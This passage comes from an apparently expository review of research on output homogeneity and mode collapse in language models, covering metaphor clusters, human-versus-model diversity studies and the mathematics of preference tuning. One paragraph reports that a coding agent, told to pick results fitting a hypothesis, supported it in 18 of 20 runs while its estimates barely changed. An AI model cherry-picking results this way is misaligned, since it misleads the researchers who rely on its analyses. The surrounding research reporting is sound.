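The grouping method could err in either direction. It puts the closest answers in the same group and then measures how close the groups are, which is partly circular and should make different ideas look less alike than they are. But dividing a pool into five groups can also split one popular idea across several of them, so that some supposedly different pairs share an idea and the baseline comes out too high. Changing the number of groups made little difference, with a median of 0.715 for three groups and 0.728 for eight.

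Labelling avoids the circularity, although a labeller can also split ideas too finely. The two methods agree closely on the median but much less on the share of pairs above 0.8. The 20% from labelling is probably the better estimate of that share, even though it rests on fewer prompts.

### What remains above the baseline

Some of the original effect remains. Schaeffer and colleagues estimate that the original paper's same-prompt pairs exceed a similarity of 0.8 about two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. They divided the original figure of 61.2% by 32% and by 20%, which gives 1.9 and 3.1.

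This ratio is rough because its two sides aren't fully comparable. The 61.2% comes from the test of min-p sampling at a temperature of 2, not from the main experiment, and it covers answers from the same model, whereas most of the different-idea pairs come from two different models. It also may not be a share of pairs. Jiang and colleagues describe it as one, but the matching chart for ordinary sampling sorts prompts by their average similarity, and the min-p chart appears to do the same. The share of prompts with an average above 0.8 can be very different from the share of individual pairs above 0.8.

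Comparing typical values avoids some of these problems. Within a single model, the average similarity in the original data was about 0.86, by the midpoint estimate in the previous section, which is roughly 0.15 above the median for different ideas. Between models, the original averages ran from 0.71 to 0.82. The lowest is no higher than the median for different ideas, and the highest is about 0.1 above it. The comparison mixes medians with averages and uses somewhat different sets of models and prompts. Still, it suggests that the new baseline weakens the case for inter-model homogeneity more than the case for intra-model repetition. Jiang and colleagues had presented inter-model homogeneity as the more serious finding.

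The baseline also varies widely between prompts. With the grouping method, the typical similarity of different ideas ranged from 0.26 to 0.90 across the 50 prompts, and it exceeded 0.8 on 11 of them. No single threshold suits prompts at both ends of this range. On those 11 prompts, a threshold of 0.8 would count many pairs of different ideas as near-copies, while on a prompt at the low end, two answers with a similarity of 0.6 might well share an idea.

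Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that their baseline includes any writing habits that models share, because every answer in it came from a language model. If all chatbots favour the same upbeat tone, that tone makes different ideas look more alike, and the extra similarity is wrongly attributed to the prompt. The similarity due to the models themselves would then be larger than it appears.

For answers to different prompts, the median similarity was 0.111 when both answers came from the same model and 0.109 when they came from different models, so a model's individual style adds almost nothing when the topics differ. This comparison can't show whether style adds more when two answers share a topic, and it can't isolate a style common to all models, which would affect both figures equally. Human answers to the same prompts would help separate the prompt's influence from the models', but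 neither paper has a usable set of them.

*Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts* (2026) addresses the same problem for stories by matching prompts instead of ideas. Its control for each prompt is the most similar other prompt in the collection. Even among the 383 prompts whose controls had a similarity of at least 0.80, some convergence between models remained on all seven narrative dimensions tested. But a cosine-based measure of overall narrative distance was almost the same for matched and identical prompts (difference −0.004, 95% interval −0.022 to 0.017).

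The paired prompts were often loosely matched. In an audit of 120 pairs, only 2 were rated as nearly equivalent and 19 as substantially aligned. Some of the convergence on the seven dimensions may therefore reflect differences in what the two prompts asked for.

### What an average of 0.8 can mean

Even with a good baseline, an average similarity does not reveal how many ideas a pool contains. Let *f* be the typical similarity of two answers with different ideas, *s* the typical similarity of two answers with the same idea, and *q* the chance that two randomly chosen answers share an idea. Then

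$$\text{average similarity}=q\,s+(1-q)\,f$$

Let *f* be 0.70 and *s* be 0.90, a value chosen for illustration. If 70% of the answers share one idea and the rest are all different, *q* is about 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49, and the average similarity is about 0.80. The average is also 0.80 if every answer expresses the same idea, but in looser wordings with a typical similarity of 0.80. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the original paper's figures have this problem, since the same average can result from different amounts of repetition. They therefore also counted ideas directly, starting with the paper's best-known example.

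### Is time a river or a weaver?

Jiang and colleagues collected 1,250 metaphors for time from 25 models and plotted them using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. Keeping only the first two directions reduced hundreds of dimensions to two. They described two clusters in the plot, a large one built on "time is a river" and a smaller one on "time is a weaver".

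If the answers formed two tight clusters, most of the variation would lie along the line between them, and a two-dimensional plot would lose little of it. Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on two collections. In their own set of 750 answers from 15 mostly newer models, the first two directions captured about 35% of the variation. In the 2,150 time metaphors from the shared data, the first two captured only 18%, and capturing 90% took 186 directions. Embeddings of ordinary text usually spread out like this, so the result is evidence against two tight clusters but not against a looser grouping.

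Both collections differ from the one behind the original plot. The 43 models in the shared data are all open-weight (anyone can download them), whereas the 25 in the plot included commercial models such as GPT-4o and Claude. The original prompt also used the phrase "a metaphor involving time", while the prompt for the new answers used "a metaphor about time". When Schaeffer and colleagues tried both wordings on 13 models, most measures barely changed.

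They also ran three clustering methods on the time metaphors, with these results:

| Method | New answers (750) | Shared answers (2,150) | Shared answers, samples of 750 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture model | 31 | 42 | 16 to 18 |
| Density-based (HDBSCAN) | 11 | 5 | 2 to 3 |
| Graph-based | 14 | 4 | 1 to 3 |

Schaeffer and colleagues stress that the methods find more than two clusters at nearly every setting they tried. The last column makes that less convincing, because two of the three methods find between one and three clusters in the shared answers when the samples are of equal size. Coarser settings can also give exactly two clusters for the full set. The counts range from 1 to 42 on the same answers, so they don't establish how many ideas there are.

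The labels are much better evidence. Claude Fable 5 read each answer and recorded everything the answer compared time to. An answer can contain several comparisons, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Time compared to | New answers | Shared answers |
|---|---|---|
| A river | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| A sculptor | 18.4% | 1.3% |
| A thief or pickpocket | 16.4% | 4.5% |
| A weaver or tapestry | 13.6% | 3.3% |

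As a check, a separate instance of a language model labelled 100 random answers from each collection without seeing the first set of labels. Its labels for whether a river was present matched the first set for all 100 of the new answers and 98 of the shared ones. Both labellers were language models, but spotting a river in a metaphor is easy.

The weaver cluster is therefore missing from the shared answers. Weavers appear in about one answer in thirty, slightly less often than thieves. However, the correction makes the models look more repetitive than the original description did, because nine answers out of ten use the same image instead of splitting into two sizeable clusters. Among the 1,995 shared answers with exactly one comparison, 92.0% used the river and only 13 involved weaving. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the answers are highly concentrated and dispute only the claim of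 two clusters.

The effective number gives some weight to rarer comparisons, and the shared answers contain 143 of these besides the river. A few models supply most of them. Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview, one of the 43 models, responded with brainstormed lists, and 66 of the comparisons appear only in its fifty answers. Removing that model reduces the effective number from 7.11 to 2.05. In the new collection, 26 of the 37 comparisons appear only in answers that list several options, and just 5 of the 15 models wrote such lists. Someone who asks a typical model for a single metaphor will probably still get a river.

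The river answers do make different points about time, such as that no moment can be kept. Claude Fable 5 recorded 49 such points among the new river answers, but some were more common than others, so the set was about as varied as 15 equally common points. Whether this counts as variety depends on what the user wanted. A poet looking for a fresh image gains little from another point about time that uses a river.

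### Why time was a favourable choice

Time is also an unusually repetitive topic. Schaeffer and colleagues had chosen it and eleven other topics before collecting any data. Average similarity within a model ranged from 0.741 for food to 0.854 for time. To compare ideas as well, Claude Fable 5 labelled two samples of 100 answers per topic, giving each answer one idea and setting aside ideas with fewer than ten answers. Here are seven of the topics, with the similarity calculated over all the models' answers together:

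| Topic | Share of most common idea | Effective number of ideas | Average similarity, all models pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change | 71.5% | 1.57 | 0.72 |
| Time | 68.0% | 1.63 | 0.70 |
| The Internet | 62.5% | 2.40 | 0.72 |
| Love | 41.0% | 3.31 | 0.62 |
| Hope | 24.0% | 4.42 | 0.68 |
| Food | 24.0% | 4.33 | 0.57 |
| Nature | 23.0% | 4.90 | 0.60 |

Only three of the twelve topics had a single idea that appeared in more than half of the answers. An effective number of ideas between 3 and 5 is still low for 100 answers from 15 models, although excluding rare ideas lowers the number. The time example fairly illustrates how repetitive models can be, but it doesn't represent how they handle metaphors in general.

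Hope and time have nearly the same pooled similarity, yet hope has almost three times as many effective ideas. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) offers a likely reason. In its tests, metaphors for hope varied more than others but stayed within one family of images, such as a light, a candle or a lighthouse. A reader would count these as different ideas, but an embedding model places them close together. The study also found that conventional metaphors can increase convergence, while less common or implausible ones moderately reduce it. The river is a very conventional metaphor for time, going back to Heraclitus.

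The pooled time metaphors have an average similarity of 0.70, which is no higher than the typical similarity of different ideas across the Infinity-Chat prompts, even though most of the metaphors share one idea. Different metaphors for time are presumably less alike than different answers to a more restrictive prompt. An average close to the general baseline is therefore poor evidence that answers are varied, just as an average of 0.8 is poor evidence that they all share one idea.

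### How many models write the most similar answers

The original paper's other test of inter-model homogeneity counts how many models produced the 50 most similar answers to a prompt, so it doesn't depend on a similarity threshold. The count averaged about 8. Jiang and colleagues compared this average only with 1, the count expected if the models were fully separate.

Schaeffer and colleagues got their figure of about 22 for full mixing by treating the 50 answers as a random draw from the pool of 1,250. The chance that the draw would miss all fifty answers of a particular model is

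$$\frac{\binom{1200}{50}}{\binom{1250}{50}}\approx 0.125$$

Each model therefore has an 87.5% chance of appearing, so the expected count for 25 models is 25 × 0.875, or about 21.9. The observed count of 8 is about a third of the way from fully separate to fully mixed.

As Schaeffer and colleagues note, the most similar answers are not a random draw, so 21.9 is only a rough guide. The selection favours models that repeat themselves closely, so the count can be low even when the models agree with each other. If all 25 models compared time to a river, but one of them wrote almost the same sentence fifty times, that model could fill the whole set and bring the count down to 1. To interpret the count of 8 properly, researchers would need the count for 25 writers known to be varied, which they leave to future work.

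### What the original authors have changed

"Artificial Hivemind" has changed since the version that Schaeffer and colleagues quote. Jiang and colleagues now describe the random pairs from different prompts as "not a matched baseline", which concedes the main objection to that comparison. Their caption for the time metaphors now refers to "two visually prominent regions in the 2D projection", a more modest claim because a projection can show two regions even when the answers don't divide into two ideas. They have also softened their wording on whether the remedy has to come from training.

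The paper still reports the count of about 8 models and mentions, in its discussion of limitations, a "river/weaver" dichotomy that the labels for the shared answers contradict. Its reference list does not include the critique, so it is unclear whether the critique prompted the changes.

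## Model answers compared with human answers

The most direct way to test whether models are unusually alike is to give people the same prompts and compare the answers. Human answers lack the habits that language models share, so they provide the baseline that Schaeffer and colleagues could only approximate.

Human answers written without AI have become hard to collect. Researchers recruit many participants through online platforms such as Prolific, which pays people for short tasks, and some of them may paste in a chatbot's reply. That would make the human answers more alike and hide part of any gap in diversity between people and models. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) cites audits that put AI contamination on Prolific at about 4%, or possibly below 1%. At least two of those audits were about automated agents, though, and a person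 who copies a few sentences is probably harder to catch. Answers collected before late 2022 avoid the problem, but they exist only for tasks set before then, and models may have trained on the ones that are public.

The comparison also depends on who answers and how often. Fifty answers from fifty people vary partly because the people differ, a source of variation that fifty answers from one model lack. Comparing the two is reasonable for studying what happens when many people use one chatbot instead of thinking for themselves, but it doesn't show that the model repeats itself more than one person would if asked fifty times. Testing whether different companies' models are unusually alike requires comparing different models with different people.

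### Three tests of divergent thinking

Wenger and Kenett (2025) made that last comparison in *We're Different, We're the Same*. They gave 22 models and 102 people three tests of divergent thinking, the ability to come up with many different ideas. In the Alternate Uses Task, participants listed creative uses for a book, a fork, a table, a hammer and a pair of pants. In Forward Flow, they started with a word such as "candle" and kept writing the next word that came to mind, up to 20 words. In the Divergent Association Task, they listed ten words that were as unrelated to each other as possible.

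These formats leave little room for a chatbot's usual tone. Wenger and Kenett joined each participant's answers to a prompt into one text, embedded it, and measured the distance between participants as one minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings. For the main analysis, they kept seven models, each from a different developer, so that closely related models wouldn't inflate the similarity.

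| Test | Average distance between models | Average distance between people | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternate Uses Task | 0.459 | 0.738 | 2.2 |
| Forward Flow | 0.534 | 0.835 | 2.0 |
| Divergent Association Task | 0.665 | 0.819 | 1.4 |

The effect size is the difference between the two averages divided by their pooled standard deviation, and values of 0.8 or more are conventionally considered large. The *p*-values are extremely small, but they deserve less weight. Seven models make only 21 pairs per prompt, and each model appears in six of them, so the pairs aren't independent.

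Wenger and Kenett also scored each participant's originality, but the gap did not show up in these scores. The models did slightly better than people on two tests and slightly worse on Forward Flow. Some of the similarity between models came from using the same words. Patel and colleagues describe a later study in which "ocean" appeared in more than 90% of models' answers to the Divergent Association Task.

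Answer format explains part of the gap on the Alternate Uses Task. The first prompt led models to write longer uses than people did, which can make texts look more alike. Wenger and Kenett reworded it until the lengths roughly matched, but this raised the models' average distance only from 0.427 to 0.459. They then kept only the one-word uses, and the distances rose to 0.708 for models and 0.850 for people. This halved the gap and cut the effect size to 1.1, which is still large. However, dropping the longer uses removed some ideas as well as phrasing.

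Two further checks support the result. Five of Meta's Llama models had an average distance of 0.441, almost the same as the 0.445 for models from different developers, so switching companies brought no clear gain in variety on this task over switching between versions of Llama. Wenger and Kenett also compared their participants with people who had taken the tests in person before chatbots were common. The new participants gave more varied answers on two tests and slightly less varied answers on the Alternate Uses Task, so they seem unlikely to have used AI heavily.

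The study's main weakness is that it collected only one set of answers per prompt from each model. *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?* (2025) warns that a model's answers can vary so much between attempts that a single attempt may badly overstate or understate its creativity. The seven models also date from 2024, although a journal version, *Large language models are homogeneously creative*, came out in March 2026. Newer models don't appear to have closed the gap with humans. Using the same embedding model on the same kind of task, Patel and colleagues found an average distance below 0.40 between different companies' latest models. Their objects and prompts were somewhat different, so the two studies' figures are only roughly comparable.

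### Better ideas in less varied sets

Terwiesch and colleagues avoided contaminated human answers by using ideas from a 2021 course. Fifty MBA students had proposed physical products for college students that could sell for $50 or less, such as a high-heeled shoe whose heel folds away. The researchers drew 200 of these ideas at random and had GPT-4 write another 200. They gave GPT-4 the same instructions as the students, and for half of its ideas they also included six ideas that had done well in earlier classes.

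College-age Americans then rated how likely they would be to buy each product, with about 20 people rating each idea. On a scale where "definitely would purchase" counts as 100%, the students' ideas averaged 40.4%, while GPT-4's averaged 46.4% without examples and 49.3% with them. The students and GPT-4 had each supplied 200 ideas, but of the 40 highest-rated, 35 came from GPT-4 and 5 from students.

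To test whether GPT-4 was simply better at writing sales copy, the researchers had it rewrite the students' ideas in its own style, and new raters scored both versions. The rewritten ideas scored less than one percentage point higher, a difference that could easily be chance.

As a set, however, GPT-4's ideas were much more alike than the students'. The average similarity was 0.221 among the students' ideas, 0.414 among the ideas GPT-4 generated without examples and 0.428 among those it generated with examples. Writing style explains little of this gap, since 80% to 90% of it remained after a language model reworded all 400 ideas.

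The two findings are compatible because each idea in a set can be good even when the ideas are similar. Two of the products in the study were an adjustable book holder and an adjustable laptop riser. Both might sell well, but they solve nearly the same problem. A company launching one product could reasonably pick either, but a company that wants to spread its risk across ten products gains little from having both, because both will fail if students don't want a stand on their desk.

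More variety didn't necessarily mean more good ideas. The further a student's idea was from the nearest GPT-4 idea, the less people wanted to buy the product. Raters also scored how novel each product seemed, and the students' ideas scored slightly higher, at about 41% against 36% to 37% for GPT-4's. But the students and GPT-4 produced the same number of ideas above the median on both novelty and purchase intent. Much of the students' advantage in novelty came from unusual products that few people wanted.

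The sevenfold result comes from one task and one model and may not hold for others. *Has AI Surpassed Humans in Creative Idea Generation?*, a meta-analysis of 17 studies by de Rooij and Biskjaer, found a small advantage for AI that was not statistically significant. *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (2026) describes the results on divergent-thinking tests as contradictory, probably because the methods differ.

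Terwiesch and colleagues reanalysed data from three other studies, which covered sustainable business ideas, the consequences of imaginary events and unusual uses for objects. The AI answers were less varied than the human answers in every comparison. The difference ranged from small, for the older GPT-3, to very large.

### One long session or many short ones

Students in the 2021 course worked independently, while GPT-4 wrote its ideas in batches. Terwiesch and colleagues later tested other models and prompting methods. They measured diversity as one minus the average similarity, using 100 ideas from each AI source.

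| Source of ideas | Diversity |
|---|---|
| Students | 0.773 |
| Four companies' models, pooled | 0.763 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.756 |
| GPT-4o, 100 ideas per session | 0.679 |
| GPT-4, no examples | 0.585 |
| o3-mini | 0.495 |
| GPT-4o, one idea per session | 0.452 |

GPT-4o's ideas were much less varied when each was requested in a fresh session, and the gap with the students was widest there. In a long session, the model's earlier ideas are in its context, so by the sixtieth idea it has usually moved past the obvious ones. In a fresh session, it starts again with the ideas it produces most often. Fresh sessions are closer to what happens when many people each ask a chatbot for an idea, so testing a model by requesting a long list can make its output look more varied than its users would find it.

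Pooled ideas from four companies' models were about as varied as the students', which seems to contradict Wenger and Kenett. Most of that variety came from the long sessions rather than from differences between companies. Three of those models scored between 0.752 and 0.756 on their own, and pooling added just 0.007 to the best of them. Nearly equal average similarity also doesn't mean the two sets contain equally many ideas.

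Terwiesch and colleagues tested more directly how much of the students' range GPT-4o could reach by measuring the distance from each student idea to the nearest GPT-4o idea. The average distance fell from 0.546 with 100 AI ideas to 0.478 with 1,000, and was still falling. The most isolated student idea remained 0.711 from the nearest AI idea. Some distance is expected, since a second class of students wouldn't have matched every idea from the first either.

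### What each further essay adds

Moon, Green and Kushlev, in *Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models (LLMs) on Creative Diversity*, measured how many new ideas each additional essay contributed, using 2,200 college admissions essays. Human essays contributed more new ideas than GPT-4 essays. The difference grew as they added essays, and it persisted when they changed the prompt and the model's settings. *What 370,000 College Essays Tell Us About A.I.’s Effects on Creativity*, a New York Times opinion piece, puts the difference at up to eight times.

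A simple example shows why the gap should grow. Suppose every essay takes its main idea at random from a stock of equally likely ideas, and the stock has *m* ideas. The expected number of different ideas in *n* essays is

$$m\left(1-\left(1-\frac{1}{m}\right)^{n}\right)$$

If the model has a stock of 20 ideas and the applicants have 200 between them, ten essays from the model will contain about 8 different ideas and ten from the applicants about 10. With a hundred essays from each, the model will reach about 20 ideas and the applicants about 79. A small sample can therefore make a repetitive source look almost as varied as people, and a study with ten answers per prompt may miss most of the difference.

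This study compares many people who each wrote one essay with one model that wrote many. Admissions essays probably sharpen that contrast, because applicants write about their own lives and a model given only the essay question has no such material. The model might produce more varied essays if each request included a different person's history. The result is therefore good evidence of what would happen if applicants let GPT-4 choose their subjects, but weaker evidence of how inventive the model is when it has the same information as the writer.

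### Analysts given the same data

Results are more favourable to AI in research analysis, a different kind of open-ended task. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) built on an earlier project in which 73 teams of researchers used the same survey data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. The teams had to choose which countries and years to include, how to measure immigration and which statistical method to use, and their estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive.

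Alizadeh and colleagues gave the task to two AI coding agents, programs that write and run their own code. Claude Code used Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Codex used OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Each agent did the whole analysis 20 times with no memory of earlier runs, and the researchers compared its results with those of 20 randomly chosen human teams. In total, Claude Code produced 1,058 regressions, Codex produced 359, and the human teams produced 342.

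Running more regressions doesn't necessarily mean making more varied choices, so the researchers recorded 174 yes-or-no decisions for every regression. They then compared pairs of regressions using Jaccard similarity, the number of choices used in both divided by the number used in at least one. If one regression uses choices A, B and C and another uses B, C and D, they share two of four choices and score 0.5.

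| Pairs of regressions | Median similarity |
|---|---|
| Codex and Codex | 0.70 |
| Claude Code and Codex | 0.55 |
| Claude Code and Claude Code | about 0.45 |
| Humans and humans | about 0.45 |
| Humans and Codex | 0.45 |
| Humans and Claude Code | 0.38 |

Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that Codex matched the methodological diversity of the human teams and Claude Code exceeded it. That conclusion fits the number of regressions well, but by similarity scores, Claude Code was only about as varied as the humans and Codex was much more uniform. The two agents' regressions also resembled each other more than the human teams' regressions did, which is modest evidence of homogeneity across models.

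Some of the narrowing was in the choice of countries, which had accounted for much of the variation between the original teams. Half of Claude Code's runs used the 13 countries from an earlier published study, compared with 30% of Codex's runs and 25% of the human teams. A quarter of the human teams included Eastern Europe, compared with 10% of Claude Code's runs and 5% of Codex's. However, Claude Code used a wider range of statistical methods than Codex and planned robustness checks that were in none of the human plans.

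The agents' estimates were mostly close to the human teams', and the agents supported the hypothesis about as often. Claude Code supported it in 2 of 20 runs and Codex in 3 of 20, compared with 8 of 72 human teams. When the prompt told the agents to select the results that best fitted the hypothesis, Claude Code supported it in 18 of 20 runs, although its estimates barely changed. Codex supported it in only 5 of 20.

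The study compares many human teams with one agent run many times, the same design in which GPT-4's essays looked repetitive. Repeated runs of one model therefore don't always produce less variety than a group of people. This is probably because an analysis involves dozens of separate decisions, so small differences can add up, whereas a metaphor or product idea may depend on one early choice. The study tested only two agents on a single problem. The researchers also supplied the question and the data, so the study doesn't show how varied the agents would be in choosing what to investigate.

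### When people write with AI

People can reject or rewrite what a model suggests, so whether using AI makes their work more similar is a separate question. In an experiment reported in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024), some writers received story ideas from a language model. Readers rated those writers' stories as more creative and enjoyable, but the stories were more alike. In *Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation* (Anderson, Shah and Kreminski, 2024), each ChatGPT user's ideas were about as varied as those of someone using a deck of creative prompt cards, but different ChatGPT users had more similar ideas. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 61 results from 19 studies and found a small homogenizing effect, which was stronger in tasks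 that constrained the subject. De Rooij and Biskjaer's conference paper, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), gives the effect size as 0.334, far below the 1.4 to 2.2 that Wenger and Kenett found between models and people, although the measures differ too much for a precise comparison. Varied wording can hide the effect. *Impersonal Statements*, a study of more than 160,000 admissions essays, found that essays written after ChatGPT's release used more varied words but expressed more similar ideas.

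## Why training makes answers converge

People give more varied answers to open-ended prompts than models do, even though models learn from text that people wrote. Researchers have looked for when in training the answers become less varied. Developers build a chatbot in stages, starting with pretraining, which produces the base model. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference tuning, it learns from judgements about which of two answers is better. Many developers then add reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that pass a program's check, such as correct solutions to maths problems. The stages after pretraining are together called post-training.

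A model repeats itself because its range of answers has narrowed, but for another company's model to give the same answer, the two models must have something in common.

### Favourites in the pretraining text

A base model learns which ideas writers use most, so it should assign a high probability to conventional metaphors, such as time as a river. If companies train their models on much of the same public text, those models would probably assign high probabilities to similar ideas.

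A model that copied human writers exactly would compare time to a river only as often as they do. Shared training text can therefore explain which answer is most common, but not why models give it so much more often than people would.

Some favourite answers come from post-training instead. AI-written stories often pair the name Elias with a lighthouse. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced this pairing in one open model to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. This is unusually direct evidence, though it covers only one pattern in one model.

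### How preference tuning shifts probabilities

Preference tuning uses a reward *r*(*y*), the reward model's score for the answer *y*. A model that pursued reward alone could drift into strange text that happens to score well, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model. If *b* is the strength of the penalty, the tuned model *p* should maximise

$$\sum_y p(y)\,r(y)\;-\;b\sum_y p(y)\ln\frac{p(y)}{p_{\text{base}}(y)}$$

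The second sum, known as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero when the two models match and grows as they move apart. To find the best *p*, define

$$p^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,p_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/b}$$

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

$$b\ln Z\;-\;b\sum_y p(y)\ln\frac{p(y)}{p^*(y)}$$

Only the second term depends on *p*. It is a KL divergence too, so the objective is highest when *p* equals *p*\*. The best tuned model therefore multiplies each base probability by exp(reward/*b*).

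Because of the exponential, small differences in reward can have large effects. Suppose a base model gives two mottos equally often and people like them equally, but the reward model scores one of them 0.2 higher. With *b* = 0.1, the tuned model will give that motto *e*², or about 7.4, times as often as the other. With *b* = 0.02, the ratio rises to about 22,000.

If the two mottos get exactly the same reward, they keep the ratio they had in the base model. If equally good answers always got the same reward, preference tuning would remove bad answers without changing the ratios among equally good ones.

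Researchers disagree about whether the penalty prevents mode collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that every answer the base model could give keeps some probability, and concludes that collapse cannot happen. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward itself pushes the model towards collapse, and that the penalty only opposes this. The formula is consistent with both arguments. Without a penalty, the highest-scoring answer takes all the probability, however small its lead. The penalty keeps the other answers possible, but a user will almost never see an answer that has one chance in 22,000.

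### A taste for familiar text

Equally good answers may not get equal rewards if raters also like familiar text. The base model's own probabilities are a convenient measure of familiarity, since that model learned what text usually looks like. Let *u*(*y*) be the usefulness of an answer and *a* the strength of the taste for familiarity, so that

$$r(y)=u(y)+a\ln p_{\text{base}}(y)$$

Putting this reward into the formula for the best tuned model gives

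$$p(y)\;\propto\;p_{\text{base}}(y)^{\,1+a/b}\;e^{u(y)/b}$$

Among equally useful answers, the last factor is the same for all of them. Tuning then simply raises the base probabilities to the power 1 + *a*/*b* and rescales them. Suppose a base model gives four equally good metaphors for time with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and *a* is twice *b*, so the power is 3. The cubes are 0.064, 0.027, 0.008 and 0.001. They add up to 0.1, so dividing by 0.1 gives the new probabilities:

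| | Base model | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| River | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Thief | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Weaver | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Candle | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Effective number of ideas | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| Chance that two answers match | 30% | 49% |

The order of the metaphors hasn't changed, but the most likely one has become much more dominant. Lowering the temperature to one third would have the same effect if temperature applied to whole answers instead of single tokens.

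Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) proposed this explanation in *Verbalized Sampling*; they are a different team from the one behind NoveltyBench. They call the preference for familiar text "typicality bias" and base the idea on psychological findings that people tend to prefer what they have seen before and can process easily.

To measure the bias, they used HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for how correct and how helpful each answer is. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the answer to which a base model assigned a higher probability also tended to be rated more helpful. The estimate of *a* was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5. For each standard deviation of difference in probability, the odds that raters found the more probable answer more helpful rose by 42% to 47%.

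Zhang and colleagues also tested five base models from Google, Alibaba and Meta on four preference datasets. The models gave the preferred answer a higher probability in 52% to 62% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Agreement was weakest, at 52% to 56%, on a dataset of human-judged summaries. One of the other datasets used GPT-4's judgements, so the pattern doesn't reflect human taste alone.

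The measured values of *a* have to be divided by the answer's length in tokens before they go into the formula. Zhang and colleagues measured *a* using the average log probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log probability of the whole answer, which is the sum over its tokens. For an answer of *n* tokens, the power is therefore 1 + *a*/(*bn*). With *a* = 0.57 and *b* = 0.1, this is about 2.1 for a five-token answer and 1.06 for a 100-token one. Without the division, it would be 6.7, far higher than in the example. A bias of the measured size could make one-line answers much more repetitive while barely affecting essays, unless the penalty is very weak.

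Two equally correct answers also aren't necessarily equally good. Clear writing may make an answer both more helpful and more probable. The data show that raters favour probable text, but they don't show that this preference causes mode collapse. Testing that would require tuning two copies of a model, one with the bias and one without. The researchers leave correcting reward models to future work. Collecting more ratings wouldn't remove the bias. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that a reward model that predicted the raters perfectly would reproduce it.

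### Base models against post-trained models

The clearest evidence that post-training narrows answers comes from comparing models before and after it. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, did this with a measure they call the branching factor, the effective number of next tokens at a typical step. If *H* is the entropy of a model's whole answers and *N* is their length in tokens, the branching factor is

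$$B=e^{H/N}$$

Small changes in the branching factor compound over the length of an answer. A 20-token answer has about 40 million equally likely versions when the branching factor is 2.4, but only about 38 when it is 1.2.

Yang and colleagues sampled fifty answers per prompt from Llama 2 and Llama 3 models on tasks that included exam questions, news and stories. Post-training typically cut the branching factor to between a half and a fifth of its original value. In the first few tokens, the drop was sometimes much larger, from about 12 to 1.2. Post-training affected the branching factor more than the model's size, its generation or the prompt's level of detail did.

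The gap depends on the sampling settings, however. On science and maths exam questions at a temperature of 0.6, the branching factor was 1.31 for the base version of Llama 3 70B and 1.28 for the post-trained version. The branching factor also counts tokens rather than ideas, so a model that starts every answer with "Sure" loses many branches even if its ideas stay just as varied.

In the first of two experiments on how the narrowing happens, the same team replaced the start of an answer with random tokens. The branching factor jumped, then fell again as the model continued writing, in both base and post-trained models. Some narrowing during an answer is therefore a normal result of a model building on its own text.

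In the second experiment, the base version of Llama 3 70B wrote the answers, but a small post-trained model supplied a word whenever the base model was unsure of the next one. Most of these words came near the start, and the base model's branching factor dropped soon after them. Yang and colleagues suggest that post-training mainly steers a model towards openings that the base model would already continue in a narrow range of ways. The experiment shows that a few typical chatbot words are enough to narrow a base model's output, but it doesn't show that this explains all the narrowing in a post-trained model. The chat format may also contribute. Chatbots wrap messages in a fixed template that marks who is speaking, and *The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues, 2025) links these templates to a loss of diversity.

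The narrowing is most extreme when a prompt asks for a random choice between equally good options. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), post-trained models gave the same option in more than 94% of attempts. On some prompts, the most likely option's raw score was more than 14 points above the alternative's. By the temperature formula, a 14-point gap gives odds of about 1.2 million to one at a temperature of 1 and about 1,100 to one at a temperature of 2.

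Dhingra cites a study by Padmakumar and He in which essays people wrote with a post-trained model were also less varied than those they wrote with a base model. However, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that some models' outputs are more varied than the data they are meant to match.

### Which stage narrows answers most

Researchers need versions of a model from each stage of training to see where variety disappears, but few developers release them. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) used Olmo 3, an open model family that includes these versions. They tested 13 versions, each with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks. They sampled 16 answers per prompt and measured diversity as one minus the average cosine similarity between answers.

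Two of the models went through all three post-training stages. The Think model, which reasons before it answers, was trained on about 2.3 million examples generated by Alibaba's QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct model, which answers directly, started from the fine-tuned Think model and was trained on about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, including three of OpenAI's GPT models. The table also includes Yang and colleagues' results for the older OLMo 2, which show how the branching factor changed on a story-writing task.

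| Model | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B Think | −62% | −4% | +4% |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% |
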